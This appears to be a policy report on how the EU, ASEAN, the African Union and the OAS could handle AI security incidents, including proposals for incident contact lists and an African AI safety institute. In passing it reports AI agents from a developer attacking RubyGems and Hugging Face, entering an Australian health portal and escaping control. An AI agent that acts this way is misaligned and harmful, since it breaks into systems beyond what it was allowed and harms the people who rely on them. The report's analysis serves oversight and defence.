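In all three cases, nobody has both the developer's evidence and control of the grid during the first hours. The Baltic states could reduce this problem by agreeing on an emergency contact with each major developer, and the Commission could ask for such contacts in its dialogues with the companies. The Baltic states could also form one of the joint hubs that the Cyber Solidarity Act provides for. The common control software is easier to address, because engineers in the three countries could test it with AI models before an attacker does. NATO members have agreed to spend up to 1.5% of GDP on infrastructure, network defence and other kinds of resilience, and this work would count towards that spending.

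### Do EU rules improve security or slow European AI?

Supporters of the AI Act argue that companies in a race will not spend enough on safety unless forced to. According to Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit*, Virkkunen warned at an AI conference in Dublin in October that competition was so intense that companies might neglect safety and spend too little time on testing. A rule that covers every company selling in Europe lets a careful developer test for longer without losing European customers to a careless one. The Act also gives governments information. Without it, the Commission would have had to rely on whatever OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose about their agents.

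So far the evidence that the rules prevent incidents is poor. The duties already applied in May and July 2026, when OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems and attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI had signed the Code a year earlier. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone at that point, so these incidents are better evidence of how the rules work without enforcement than with it. A fair test would be to compare the incidents of 2027 with those of 2026, but this would be difficult because better reporting would make 2027 look worse.

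Critics answer that Europe's security also depends on having its own capable AI companies, and that the Act makes them harder to build. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The EU left the duties on models with systemic risk in force.

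These duties do place a greater burden on newcomers. If compliance takes ten specialists who each cost $200,000 a year, it costs $2 million a year. Renting the chips for a training run at the threshold costs about $14 million, so compliance would add about 14%. For a run fifty times larger, which would cost about $700 million, it would add about 0.3%. A European company trying to catch up would therefore notice the cost, while OpenAI or Google would not. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern would hold for any cost that doesn't grow with the model.

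The Act is still unlikely to be the reason Europe has no leading developer. The American companies were ahead before any of these duties applied, and Europe has less capital, less computing power and more expensive electricity. Virkkunen herself says that frontier AI needs far more investment than public funds can provide. Removing the safety duties would save a company like Mistral a few million dollars, which wouldn't buy the hundreds of thousands of chips it would need to compete.

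Strict enforcement could also harm European defenders. If the Commission withdrew a model after an incident, hospitals and utilities that used it to find flaws would lose access, much as foreign users did when Washington suspended two models in June. Recalling a model is therefore better suited to cases where the system is plainly dangerous than to cases where a developer files its reports late. Fines and binding commitments penalize the developer while letting its customers keep using the model.

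The United States may retaliate as well. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. Most of the governments that retaliation would affect also rely on American forces through NATO. A Baltic government might think the Commission's case is sound but still want it delayed.

When EU leaders met in Dublin in November, they discussed both strengthening Europe's AI industry and dealing with the risks, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). These aims conflict less than they appear to in the argument about the Act, because the duties that matter most for security apply to a few very large models. The Commission could raise the threshold above 10²⁵ operations, as the Act allows, to spare smaller European developers, while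 keeping its power to designate any model that turns out to be dangerous. It would lose early notice of some mid-sized models, but its 40 safety staff could spend more time on the companies whose agents have already escaped.

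## What can ASEAN and its partners do in the Asia-Pacific?

ASEAN is unusual in chairing forums where ministers from both the United States and China meet their Southeast Asian counterparts several times a year. It cannot call on allied forces, as NATO can, or fine a developer, as the EU can. At the forums, ministers have discussed AI mainly as a source of growth. A government that wants a warning system for dangerous AI would have to propose it at the right meeting, because each forum can decide different things.

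### Which ASEAN meeting can decide what

ASEAN's 11 members act by consensus. Five sets of meetings already deal with AI or could take it up.

| Meeting | Who attends | What it can adopt | Work relevant to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital ministers | The 11 ASEAN members | Guides, work plans and networks | The AI working group, the AI Safety Network and the Regional CERT |
| ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) | The 11 ASEAN members | Joint statements, exercises and hotlines between ministries | A 2025 statement on military AI |
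| ADMM-Plus | The ASEAN defence ministers and those of Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States | Voluntary cooperation, mostly through expert working groups | A working group on cyber security |
| ASEAN Regional Forum | Foreign ministers of 27 participants | Voluntary confidence-building measures | A directory of contacts for cyber incidents |
| East Asia Summit | Leaders of the 19 states in ADMM-Plus | Political declarations | Discussion among leaders, with no operational body to follow it up |

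ASEAN's digital ministers are currently responsible for AI. Their Working Group on AI Governance dates from March 2024, and in January 2025 they widened its mandate to include leading and coordinating ASEAN's AI work, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA. ASEAN's main AI documents, all voluntary for companies and governments, are a 2024 guide to governance and ethics, a 2025 supplement on generative AI, and a roadmap for responsible AI that runs to 2030.

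The digital ministers have no authority over armed forces. If an AI agent got into a naval network, or if two members wanted to limit what their drones may do, the defence ministers would have to act. If the agent came from an American or Chinese company, ASEAN would need to use one of the wider meetings, which both countries attend.

Agreement is also easiest to block in the wider meetings. In 2015 ADMM-Plus failed to issue a joint declaration because China and the United States disagreed over the South China Sea. The East Asia Summit failed to adopt a leaders' statement in 2024. Agreement is still possible, and in November 2025 ADMM-Plus adopted the *Joint Statement by the ASEAN Defence Ministers’ Meeting Plus* (2025).

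ASEAN can also make binding law if its members want it enough. At their Manila summit in November 2026, they signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, about three years after negotiations began. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, describes it as legally binding and region-wide in *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026). The agreement provides for cooperation on AI, but Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described its two main priorities as easier cross-border payments and common customs declarations, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. Nobody has proposed a similar treaty for AI incidents, but the trade agreement gives a rough idea of how long one would take.

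### The AI Safety Network

ASEAN's only body dedicated to AI safety is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or AI SAFE. It has moved slowly from idea to institution:

- In January 2025 the digital ministers approved the project, and Malaysia led a feasibility study.
- On 26 October 2025 ASEAN's leaders adopted the *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025).
- In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed it, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported.
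- On 18 July 2026 Kao told a meeting in Shanghai that ASEAN would formally establish the network "within this year".

The ASEAN AI Safety Network is voluntary and non-binding. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists its tasks as sharing knowledge, coordinating research and helping members develop safeguards, while respecting national sovereignty. MyDIGITAL, the Malaysian government agency that ran the preparations, says in its statement *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) that the network will support the digital ministers' senior officials and the working group on AI. The network can therefore advise the officials who write ASEAN's guides, but it cannot require a developer to hand over a model or report an incident.

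Funding is the larger uncertainty. The leaders left it to the digital ministers to find sustainable funding and decide how the network would operate. Three months later the ministers adopted ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), which contains no budget or staff numbers for the network. Kao's July speech contains none either, and he did not mention any finished work. A secretariat of five people could keep a mailing list and organise workshops, but testing models would take engineers, computing power and agreements with developers. Malaysia would probably have to pay for much of this itself or find a partner to do so.

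In the Hanoi declaration, the ministers agreed to deepen cooperation on AI by harmonising policy and strengthening "collective safety efforts" under the working group, with support from the network. Their examples suggest that they first want to share good practice on AI infrastructure, explore practical uses and set up sandboxes, which here means supervised trials of new products. They did not mention dangerous capabilities, tests of the most capable models, or agents that escape control.

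Members already have some of the expertise the network would need. Singapore belongs to the international network of safety institutes and helped lead its second joint test. It also organised a regional exercise in which experts tried to make advanced models fail on local languages and values. According to *Strengthening global AI safety*, published by the OECD, the participants came from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, and from partners including China, India, Japan and South Korea. China is not part of the international network, so ASEAN may be able to include Chinese testers in joint work when the Western-led group cannot. But a model's ability to break into a power company is a much more sensitive subject than bias in its answers.

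Malaysia has announced its own safety institute. Lowyat.NET's *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO* lists testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system do harm) among the institute's planned duties. If the institute gets the staff to do this work, the regional secretariat in the same city could use its results. The other ten ASEAN members would benefit from tests that most of them could not afford, but they would depend on Malaysia to choose which models to test and to disclose worrying results.

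### The Regional CERT

The ASEAN Regional CERT is closer to being useful in an emergency. It opened in Singapore in October 2024 and helps the members' national CERTs exchange information. In the Hanoi declaration, the ministers tasked it with timely information sharing across borders, joint incident response and capacity building.

Singapore offered to host the centre and pay up to about $10 million over ten years. That comes to about $90,000 a year for each of the 11 members, enough for a coordination desk but not for teams that can rebuild a hospital's network. The national CERTs do the hands-on work. They practise working together in an annual drill that Singapore has run since 2006, and to which it has invited partners from outside the region. The 2024 drill was about attacks that use AI.

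The digital ministers have not connected the CERT to the AI Safety Network. Their declaration covers the CERT in its paragraph on secure digital systems and the network in its paragraph on AI, and neither paragraph mentions the other. If a tester in Kuala Lumpur found that a new open-weight model could break into records software used by many of the region's hospitals, the tester would need to tell the CERT in Singapore privately before publishing, so that the hospitals could repair the software first. The ministers oversee both bodies, so they could order this kind of private reporting themselves, and it would need no money and no approval from a foreign government.

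### What the defence ministers agreed

On 26 February 2025, in Penang, ASEAN's defence ministers adopted their *Joint Statement on Cooperation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in the Defence Sector*. In the preamble, the ministers acknowledge that their own armed forces are adopting AI. They name an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict as risks. They also recognise the need for safeguards, including some on human judgement and control over the use of force.

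The commitments that follow are weaker. The ministers promise to:

- promote accountable use of AI, on the principle that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines";
- promote cooperation to narrow the gaps between their forces, for example through training, joint research and agreed transfers of technology;
- develop cooperation through three existing defence bodies for cyber security;
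- encourage the ADMM-Plus expert groups to include AI in their work where appropriate.

The ministers' statement mentions human control only in the preamble, where they recognise the need for it. Under its principle of accountability, a government could put an officer on trial after an AI-assisted strike on civilians, but the officer would not have to approve the strike beforehand. The statement also sets no deadlines and does not require states to notify their neighbours of anything.

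The ASEAN defence ministers' statement is mainly about the AI that armies buy and use. It has no plan for a stray agent from a foreign company that enters a defence ministry's network without permission. The most useful part for this purpose is its list of bodies. The ASEAN Cyber Defence Network links the members' military cyber centres. The ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence, in Singapore, circulates reports on cyber threats. The ADMM-Plus working group on cyber security includes the eight partner countries. These bodies already meet, so the ministers could give them a task relating to AI without creating a new one.

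ASEAN's members would start from different levels of capability. A network of defence research institutes, in a report published by Singapore's RSIS, identifies vulnerability to cyber attacks and disparities in AI among the members as a key challenge. Singapore's armed forces have a separate digital service with its own specialists. Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN in October 2025, has about 1.4 million people and a very small army. Any scheme that requires both countries to analyse an AI agent's commands overnight will fail in Timor-Leste.

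### What the partners offered in Manila

When leaders from ASEAN and its partners met in Manila from 15 to 17 November 2026, Japan made the offer most relevant to security. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced the launch of a Japan–ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership to address risks from the rapid development of AI, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI*. The two sides had prepared for this in January, when their digital ministers adopted the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026) on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

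The governments have yet to publish terms for the partnership, and the Philippine newspaper's account of the launch contains no budget, timetable or list of projects. Japan could contribute a good deal, because its safety institute has helped lead joint tests and the country was on a partial list of those with organisations that could use Claude Mythos Preview. Japanese and Southeast Asian testers could sensibly start by checking together whether safeguards work in Thai, Vietnamese or Tagalog.

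China's offer was broader and had less to do with safety. China and ASEAN designated 2027 as their Year of AI cooperation, and Premier Li Qiang proposed "AI plus" cooperation to drive economic growth, according to the Chinese state outlet Global Times (2026). The outlet gives two examples, one of which bears on a shared risk. The disease control centre in Chongzuo, a Chinese border city, and neighbouring Vietnamese provinces have set up a bilingual AI platform to detect outbreaks early. The other is a system for growing tropical crops in Laos and Cambodia.

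Malaysia wanted stronger cooperation between ASEAN and China on safeguards against emerging risks, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). The summit's four outcome documents covered the partnership's fifth anniversary, energy, forestry, and progress on an existing plan of action, according to Daily Tribune's *Trade, security top agendas on ASEAN Summit Day 2* (2026), and none was specifically about AI. However, El Balad reported that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said China had agreed to transfer AI technology and provide more training to Malaysia and other ASEAN members.

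South Korea proposed an "AI Companionship Initiative" meant to spread the benefits of AI, according to Head Topics' *South Korea President Lee Jae Myung Proposes AI and Creative Industries Initiatives* (2026). South Korea was one of three partners that offered AI cooperation within two days.

The United States offered less to ASEAN as a group. President Trump arrived late on the last day and missed the main summit, and ASEAN's leaders stayed for a special meeting with him after the closing ceremony. They adopted ten principles for working with companies against online scams but reached no agreement on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump wants to make a pitch for the US in ASEAN*. Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles* reported that Trump told them the United States led the world in "super intelligence" by a wide margin and would keep its lead.

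The United States had been more practical in the past. The chair's statement of the 2025 ASEAN–US summit records American cyber training for officials from the ASEAN Secretariat and member states, and a sixth cyber policy dialogue in October 2025. In Manila, the United States instead put its AI money into a smaller group, the Quad. With India, Australia and Japan, it announced an AI accelerator and more than $85 million to expand access to trusted AI systems across the Indo-Pacific.

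ASEAN did not negotiate the American decision that had the clearest effect on the region. On the eve of Trump's arrival, the US government issued a rule to curb remote Chinese access to AI servers in five countries. The Straits Times reports that four of them, including Singapore, are in Southeast Asia. A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them by renting time on a server in a third country, which the rule is meant to limit. Data-centre operators in the four countries may lose customers because of the rivalry between the US and China.

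### What several partners can replace, and what they cannot

ASEAN gains from having several partners because they compete for influence. If Japan cuts its training budget, officials from Laos can attend a course in Seoul or Beijing. A member that dislikes one partner's terms can also point to another's, which gives small states some bargaining power.

This protection works only where one partner can replace another. Training and help with writing rules are easy to replace, but advanced chips are not, because the United States can restrict exports of the best ones even when they are made in Taiwan. Japan also cannot replace an American developer's restricted model, since Japan would need the same permission to use it. No ASEAN member is on the partial list of countries with access to Mythos Preview, despite good relations with Japan, South Korea and China.

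China is the obvious alternative supplier because its developers publish capable open-weight models. *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that more countries may turn to these cheaper, more open models if Washington forces them to choose. But also relying on Chinese engineers to adapt and repair the systems would create a different risk for the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei, whose claims in the South China Sea conflict with China's. During a confrontation, the people who understand the AI software in one of these countries' ports could be working for China.

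Cooperation on rules can create dependence too. Xu Liping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that ASEAN countries can take part in China's efforts to build international mechanisms for AI governance. This would give them a say in rules that matter to them. It could also leave them following standards that Chinese companies helped to write, much as foreign firms follow some EU rules.

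Relying on American technology has a domestic downside for the Philippines. The US programme Pax Silica aims to counter China's dominance in semiconductors and rare earths. Its main Philippine project is a 1,620-hectare AI manufacturing hub north of Manila, which has drawn protests because it threatens to displace Indigenous families, according to The Jakarta Post's *Global powers converge on Manila as ASEAN summit kicks off* (2026).

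Even Japan's partnership carries diplomatic risk. At the same summit, Takaichi linked the vulnerabilities that AI creates with "arbitrary export restrictions", and a joint statement expressed concern over "economic coercion", according to Anews' *ASEAN, Japan hold 29th summit in Manila, pledge stronger cooperation* (2026). Beijing could take both phrases as aimed at China. Cambodia and Laos, which have close ties with China, will be more comfortable in the partnership if it concentrates on testing and stays out of trade disputes.

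Joanne Lin of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, told The Straits Times that ASEAN countries may not have to choose outright between the two powers. But she thinks it is getting harder for them to stay technologically neutral, because chips, cloud services and applications depend on one another. She expects them to judge each offer by its benefits. For security work, that probably means accepting training and tests from everyone while keeping any supplier that could be party to a conflict out of the most sensitive networks.

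### Would a mechanism of ASEAN's own help?

The incident channel between the United States and China gave ASEAN's members a reason to consider their own arrangements. Phar and Li (2026) argue in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* that the channel will manage crises between the two powers but will not protect Southeast Asia from the collateral damage of frontier technology.

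The year's incidents support the first half of this argument. Australia is a close American ally, yet it waited 83 days to learn that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal. A Southeast Asian country has no stronger claim to a developer's attention. Nothing published about the channel obliges Washington or Beijing to warn a third country, even about an incident they are already discussing.

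The second half is harder to defend. If the agent had entered an Indonesian health portal instead, an ASEAN mechanism would not have revealed the breach, because only OpenAI had the records. Once Indonesia knew, it could have helped its neighbours by warning them to check similar software. But an agreement among 11 countries, none of which has a frontier developer, cannot make a foreign company search its records sooner.

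Sceptics also object that ASEAN's voluntary rules and principle of non-interference will make any mechanism weak, and they have plenty of evidence. ASEAN's leaders agreed on five steps with Myanmar's military ruler in April 2021, but the military went on fighting. China and ASEAN agreed in 2002 to work towards a code of conduct for the South China Sea. Twenty-four years later, negotiators have provisionally agreed on 80% of a draft, according to Global Times.

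A binding treaty might not solve the problem either. Smoke from forest and peat fires in Indonesia regularly drifts over Singapore and Malaysia. ASEAN's members signed a legally binding agreement to prevent this in 2002, but Indonesia did not ratify it until 2014, and the following year it had some of the worst fires on record. The agreement had no penalties, and landowners gained from the burning while people in neighbouring countries breathed the smoke.

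ASEAN members accept help from its disaster relief centre in Jakarta after typhoons and earthquakes because the centre acts when they ask, and because admitting that a typhoon has struck doesn't embarrass a government. Japan has promised to keep funding the centre. An AI incident may be harder to admit, depending on whose system caused it. If an American company's agent breaks into a Thai ministry, Thailand has little reason to hide it and its neighbours have good reason to listen. If the agent belongs to a member's own army, that government will probably stay silent, and the other members can cite non-interference as an excuse not to ask.

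The objection therefore counts heavily against inspections and limits on military AI that ASEAN would have to enforce. Thailand and Cambodia fought across their border in 2025, and neither would now let the other's officers examine its drones. The objection counts much less against a system for passing on warnings about foreign agents, because no member would have to admit to anything. ASEAN would do well to start with such a system and to include the two countries whose companies hold the evidence.

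Duties on companies would have to come from national law. Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025, and Malaysia is preparing a bill. If several members required developers that sell in their countries to report incidents, the Regional CERT would have reports to share. Most members have small markets, but ASEAN as a whole has about 600 million potential customers, which gives developers a reason to comply.

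### A contact list for AI incidents under ADMM-Plus

One modest addition would be a list of contacts for AI incidents that all 19 ADMM-Plus states keep up to date. ADMM-Plus suits this because both the United States and China belong and its cyber working group meets regularly. Its members' defence ministries would also decide whether an intrusion looks like an attack. The ASEAN Regional Forum includes both countries too, but North Korea, whose hackers steal to fund the state, is also a member, so other governments might hold back their best contacts.

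A single list is much simpler than a set of hotlines. Nineteen states form 19 × 18 ÷ 2 = 171 pairs, so separate arrangements would take up to 171 agreements. One list takes 19 entries. Each entry would have the basics of any crisis channel: an office that is always staffed, a backup line and a way to verify messages. It would also contain:

- the national CERT's contact, since most incidents so far have struck civilian systems;
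- the languages the staff speak;
- for the United States and China, an office that can reach the main developers in its country at once.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent enters a Philippine navy logistics server through a rented machine in Hong Kong during a standoff at a disputed reef. The navy suspects China. Using the list, Manila can call Beijing and Washington within minutes and send them the address and account name the agent used. The American office passes these details to the largest developers, which search for them in their records of recent tests. This is much faster than reading through every run.

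Manila would learn from the call within a day whether anyone admitted to a test, and it could delay its own response until then. The call alone would prove nothing, because a Chinese official could deny an attack that China had launched, and an American developer might find nothing if the agent was running on an open-weight model.

The list could go through the existing machinery in 2027, when Singapore chairs ASEAN:

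1. Singapore and one partner, perhaps Australia after its own experience, write a concept paper of two or three pages. The paper cites the defence ministers' 2025 promise to encourage work on AI in the expert groups.
2. The working group on cyber security agrees on the form of an entry and the wording of a first message. It also tries the list in an exercise with invented incidents.
3. Senior defence officials from the ASEAN members, and then from all 19 states, settle any objections.
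4. The ministers approve the list by consensus at their annual meeting. They describe it as voluntary and without prejudice to any state's legal position.
5. The cyber centre in Singapore keeps the list and calls every office once a quarter.

The test calls are essential. If each entry has a 5% chance of going out of date in any quarter, about 66% of entries (0.95⁸) would still be correct after two years without checks, leaving around six of the 19 states unreachable. Calling 19 offices every quarter comes to 76 calls a year, which one official could manage alongside other work.

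The most likely complaint about a separate ADMM-Plus contact list is that it would duplicate existing channels. The ASEAN Regional Forum has a cyber directory, the United Nations has a global one, and ASEAN's defence ministers have had their own hotline since 2017. A government could address this by naming the same office on every list. But the hotline connects ministers, who cannot say what an AI agent did to a server, and neither directory has a field for someone who can reach an AI developer at night. If the UN added such a field to its directory, ADMM-Plus would have less need for a separate list.

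China might suspect that the list is an American attempt to collect information about its laboratories. The United States might argue that its bilateral channel with China is enough, or object to giving Russia a number to call. The sponsors could point out that an entry discloses only a telephone number and that nobody has to answer any particular question. Both powers could name the office that already staffs their bilateral channel, so joining would take almost no extra work. If they still refused, the other 17 states could keep a list among themselves. That would help them warn one another but would leave out the governments closest to the developers.

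Small members may worry that they cannot staff an office overnight. The Regional CERT could take calls for them and wake the right official, if its budget grows to cover night shifts. Some governments will also dislike reporting a hospital's computer problems to a defence ministry, where officers may be quick to assume that a hostile state is responsible. To address this, the form can name the CERT as the first contact and the defence office as the second, to be used if someone suspects a hostile state.

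Political quarrels could still interrupt the work. In July 2022 the United States, Australia and New Zealand stayed away from a Moscow meeting of the ADMM-Plus expert group on counter-terrorism that Russia and Myanmar co-chaired. A boycott would disrupt a contact list less, because the list remains in use between meetings, as long as the centre in Singapore keeps making its calls and the offices keep answering.

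## What could be built in Africa, Latin America and the Pacific?

ASEAN's members could assign AI incidents to bodies that already have staff. Most governments in Africa, Latin America and the Pacific islands have less money and fewer engineers for this work, and many of their networks are weak. What each region could set up soonest depends on what its regional body already does.

| Region | Main body | What it can build on | What it lacks |
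| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | African Union (AU), 55 members | A continental AI strategy and a Peace and Security Council whose decisions members have agreed to carry out | Money, and a finished policy on AI and security |
| Latin America | Organization of American States (OAS), which includes the United States and Canada | Named contacts for cyber matters and a network of CERTs | A common AI security framework, and agreement on who should lead |
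| Pacific | Pacific Islands Forum, 18 members including Australia and New Zealand | A broad definition of security and long experience of sharing services | Staff |

### What the African Union has asked for

The AU adopted its Continental AI Strategy in 2024. Most of it concerns development, but one of its 15 areas for action is technical standards for safe and secure AI. According to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), the AU calls under that heading for flexible rules for advanced systems, an annual African conference on AI safety and security, and a group of experts to assess how AI affects peace and security. The AU has since appointed the experts.

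The AU's Peace and Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 13 June 2024. In its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)*, it asked the AU Commission, which is the organisation's secretariat, for a long list of work, including:

- a comprehensive study of what AI means for peace, security, democracy and development, "as soon as possible";
- a Common African Position on the same subject;
- frameworks to oversee the responsible use of AI in military operations;
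- an advisory group to propose ways of governing AI, including military AI, and report to the Council every six months.

The study and the common position were still unfinished when ministers returned to the subject 22 months later, on 16 April 2026. In its *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)*, the Council asked the Commission to speed up both. It also told the Commission to explore setting up an African Centre of Excellence on AI, to speed up the creation of an African Fund for AI, and to bring AI tools into the AU's early-warning system for conflicts. It gave no budget or deadline for the centre or the fund.

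The ministers named cybercrime, disinformation, privacy violations, technology-facilitated violence and the possible weaponisation of AI as dangers. They did not mention agents that escape control, biological misuse, tests of advanced models or incident notification. They called for Africans to have more access to foreign companies' technology and source code. A tester would learn little about an advanced model from source code alone, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from the parameters set during training. Permission to run the model with its safeguards switched off would be far more useful.

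Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, see the April meeting as the start of a more realistic approach, after an enthusiastic first meeting in 2024. They work at Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council. They want the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons and drone warfare, since drones are already a preferred weapon in several African conflicts. They also warn that separate initiatives across the AU could fragment its policy. A centre of excellence, a network of national centres, an advisory group and an annual conference could easily compete for the same few experts.

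Without waiting for the study, the Council could ask each member to name an office that takes calls about incidents involving AI agents. Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, has proposed African mechanisms for monitoring, early warning and rapid response, according to APA News' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*. He was mainly concerned with manipulated information, but the same contacts could pass on a warning about an intrusion. The AU's 2014 treaty on cyber security and data protection, the Malabo Convention, also encourages states to exchange information on cyber threats through CERTs. It took effect only in 2023, when a fifteenth state ratified it, so a list of contacts should not depend on ratification.

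### The proposal for an African AI safety institute

Segun and colleagues, who work mainly at African universities and research centres, published a more specific plan in August 2025. It has five parts:

1. AI policy based on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to harm.
2. An African AI Safety Institute.
3. Public education about AI, from schoolchildren to policymakers.
4. An early-warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
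5. An annual AU forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

Few governments appear to have started this work. Of the 41 African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI, only 11 showed any activity, by government or anyone else, on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The index's data end in November 2023, before the African Union adopted its AI strategy, so the position has probably improved since.

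The institute would test African models, study risks in the region and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The forum would publish a yearly report on incidents and gaps in the rules, and negotiate with foreign technology companies on behalf of all its members.

The early-warning system is the riskiest part of the plan. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for malicious content, and some governments would be tempted to count criticism of themselves as malicious. Segun and colleagues themselves report activists' fears that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe could misuse facial recognition cameras. An independent operator, with rules against handing over individuals' messages, would reduce this danger. The system would not detect an AI agent inside a ministry's network, so it could not replace a CERT.

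### What the institute would cost, and what money would not buy

Segun and colleagues give no budget or staff numbers for the institute. The illustrative estimate below uses the UK institute's cost of $85 per attempt at a simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.6, and assumes that ten models each make ten attempts on each of three simulated networks.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
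| Staff | 30 people at $80,000 each | $2.4 million |
| Chips to run open-weight models | 16 rented chips at $2 an hour, day and night | $280,000 |
| Tests of closed models | 300 attempts at $85 | $25,500 |
| Premises, security and travel | | $1 million |
| **Total** | | **About $3.7 million** |

If the AU's 55 members shared the $3.7 million equally, it would cost each about $67,000. The total is less than 1% of the AU's annual budget of roughly $600 million, although members often pay late and foreign donors finance much of the AU's programme work. The United Kingdom started its own institute with £100 million. An African team funded with $3.7 million could run and adapt other institutes' tests but would seldom invent new ones.

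**Computing power** is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Segun and colleagues note that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, and conclude that African groups would find complex evaluations of frontier models difficult. But testers can examine closed models on the developer's computers, paying for each use, and rent chips abroad to run open-weight models. An institute that rents chips is exposed to American export rules, so it should keep at least one server of its own.

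Staff will be harder to find and keep. An engineer who can set up a simulated power company and run agents against it could earn several times $80,000 at a developer in London or San Francisco. The institute could lose a third of its team in a year. It would be less vulnerable if it paid for posts at several universities instead of gathering everyone in one new building. Engineers at universities can also teach their replacements.

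The institute may be unable to buy access to closed models. No African country was on the partial list of those with access to Claude Mythos Preview. Kenya's membership of the international network of safety institutes gives African testers one way to take part in joint evaluations, but it does not oblige developers to give them access to their models. Until a developer does so, the institute could work on open-weight models.

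### Latin America has contacts but no agreed leader

Latin American governments have made binding security agreements, including the Treaty of Tlatelolco and the agreement under which Argentina and Brazil carry out nuclear inspections through ABACC. They have no common framework for the security risks of AI, but they have some of the arrangements needed to handle incidents. Since 2018, members of the Organization of American States (OAS) have adopted 11 voluntary confidence-building measures for cyberspace. Under these, states agree to share their cyber policies, name contacts at the political level and in their foreign ministries, and develop scales for rating the severity of incidents. The OAS also runs CSIRTAmericas, a network that government computer emergency response teams in about 20 countries use to share warnings.

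These contacts might have to handle attacks like those on Costa Rica in 2022. In April, the criminal group Conti attacked the finance ministry and other agencies with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The president declared a national emergency. Weeks later, a second attack forced the public health service to shut down computers and return to paper. The United States later promised $25 million in help. An AI agent could cause similar damage without anyone demanding a ransom, and officials would have no criminal group to identify or negotiate with.

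For each contact, OAS members could also list someone who understands AI agents and, where one exists, a developer's emergency line. They would gain most if the United States, the only member with leading frontier developers, agreed to pass on warnings about American models, but a voluntary measure could not compel it to do so. Politics also limits the OAS's reach, since Nicaragua left in 2023 and Cuba does not take part.

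### What the Geneva study found

Four students at the Geneva Graduate Institute (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues) studied whether informal diplomacy could reduce catastrophic AI risk. They define informal diplomacy as flexible talks that include companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Their project, *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (2026), combined a literature review with expert surveys and semi-structured interviews. The general survey had 17 respondents, but the main report does not give the number of interviews.

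The African Union has a continental AI strategy, but Latin America does not. In the results for Latin America, 77.8% of respondents saw the lack of a regional framework as a constraint, and 55.6% rated the chance of meaningful agreement on AI standards within two to three years at two out of five. The Latin American percentages are all consistent with a group of nine people, in which case 77.8% would be seven of them. One interviewee disagreed with the majority and thought the lack of a framework gave governments useful flexibility.

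Respondents divided almost evenly over whether the lead should go to CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, or Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. Some interviewees suggested the OAS as a political framework but said that it could not enforce certain decisions. The disagreement matters less for incident warnings, because the OAS runs a network of CERTs and neither CEPAL nor Mercosur has a comparable one. Governments could use the OAS for warnings and decide separately who should harmonise their laws.

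Across all regions, the experts considered capacity building, incident reporting and a shared classification of risks the most feasible kinds of cooperation. They thought governments and companies were least likely to share computing power or details of advanced models. This supports starting with contacts and reports, and suggests that an African institute would struggle with any work that depends on developers.

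Ebner and colleagues recommend the AU's approach as a starting point for Latin America, but their evidence is thin. They had trouble reaching African experts, and some planned interviews fell through. They also combine African and Latin American experts' ratings of how well their regions can prepare for AI risks into one score, so the survey cannot show that a continental body helps. The Council's record suggests only that a regional body gives governments somewhere to send a request, and that they may wait years for a result.

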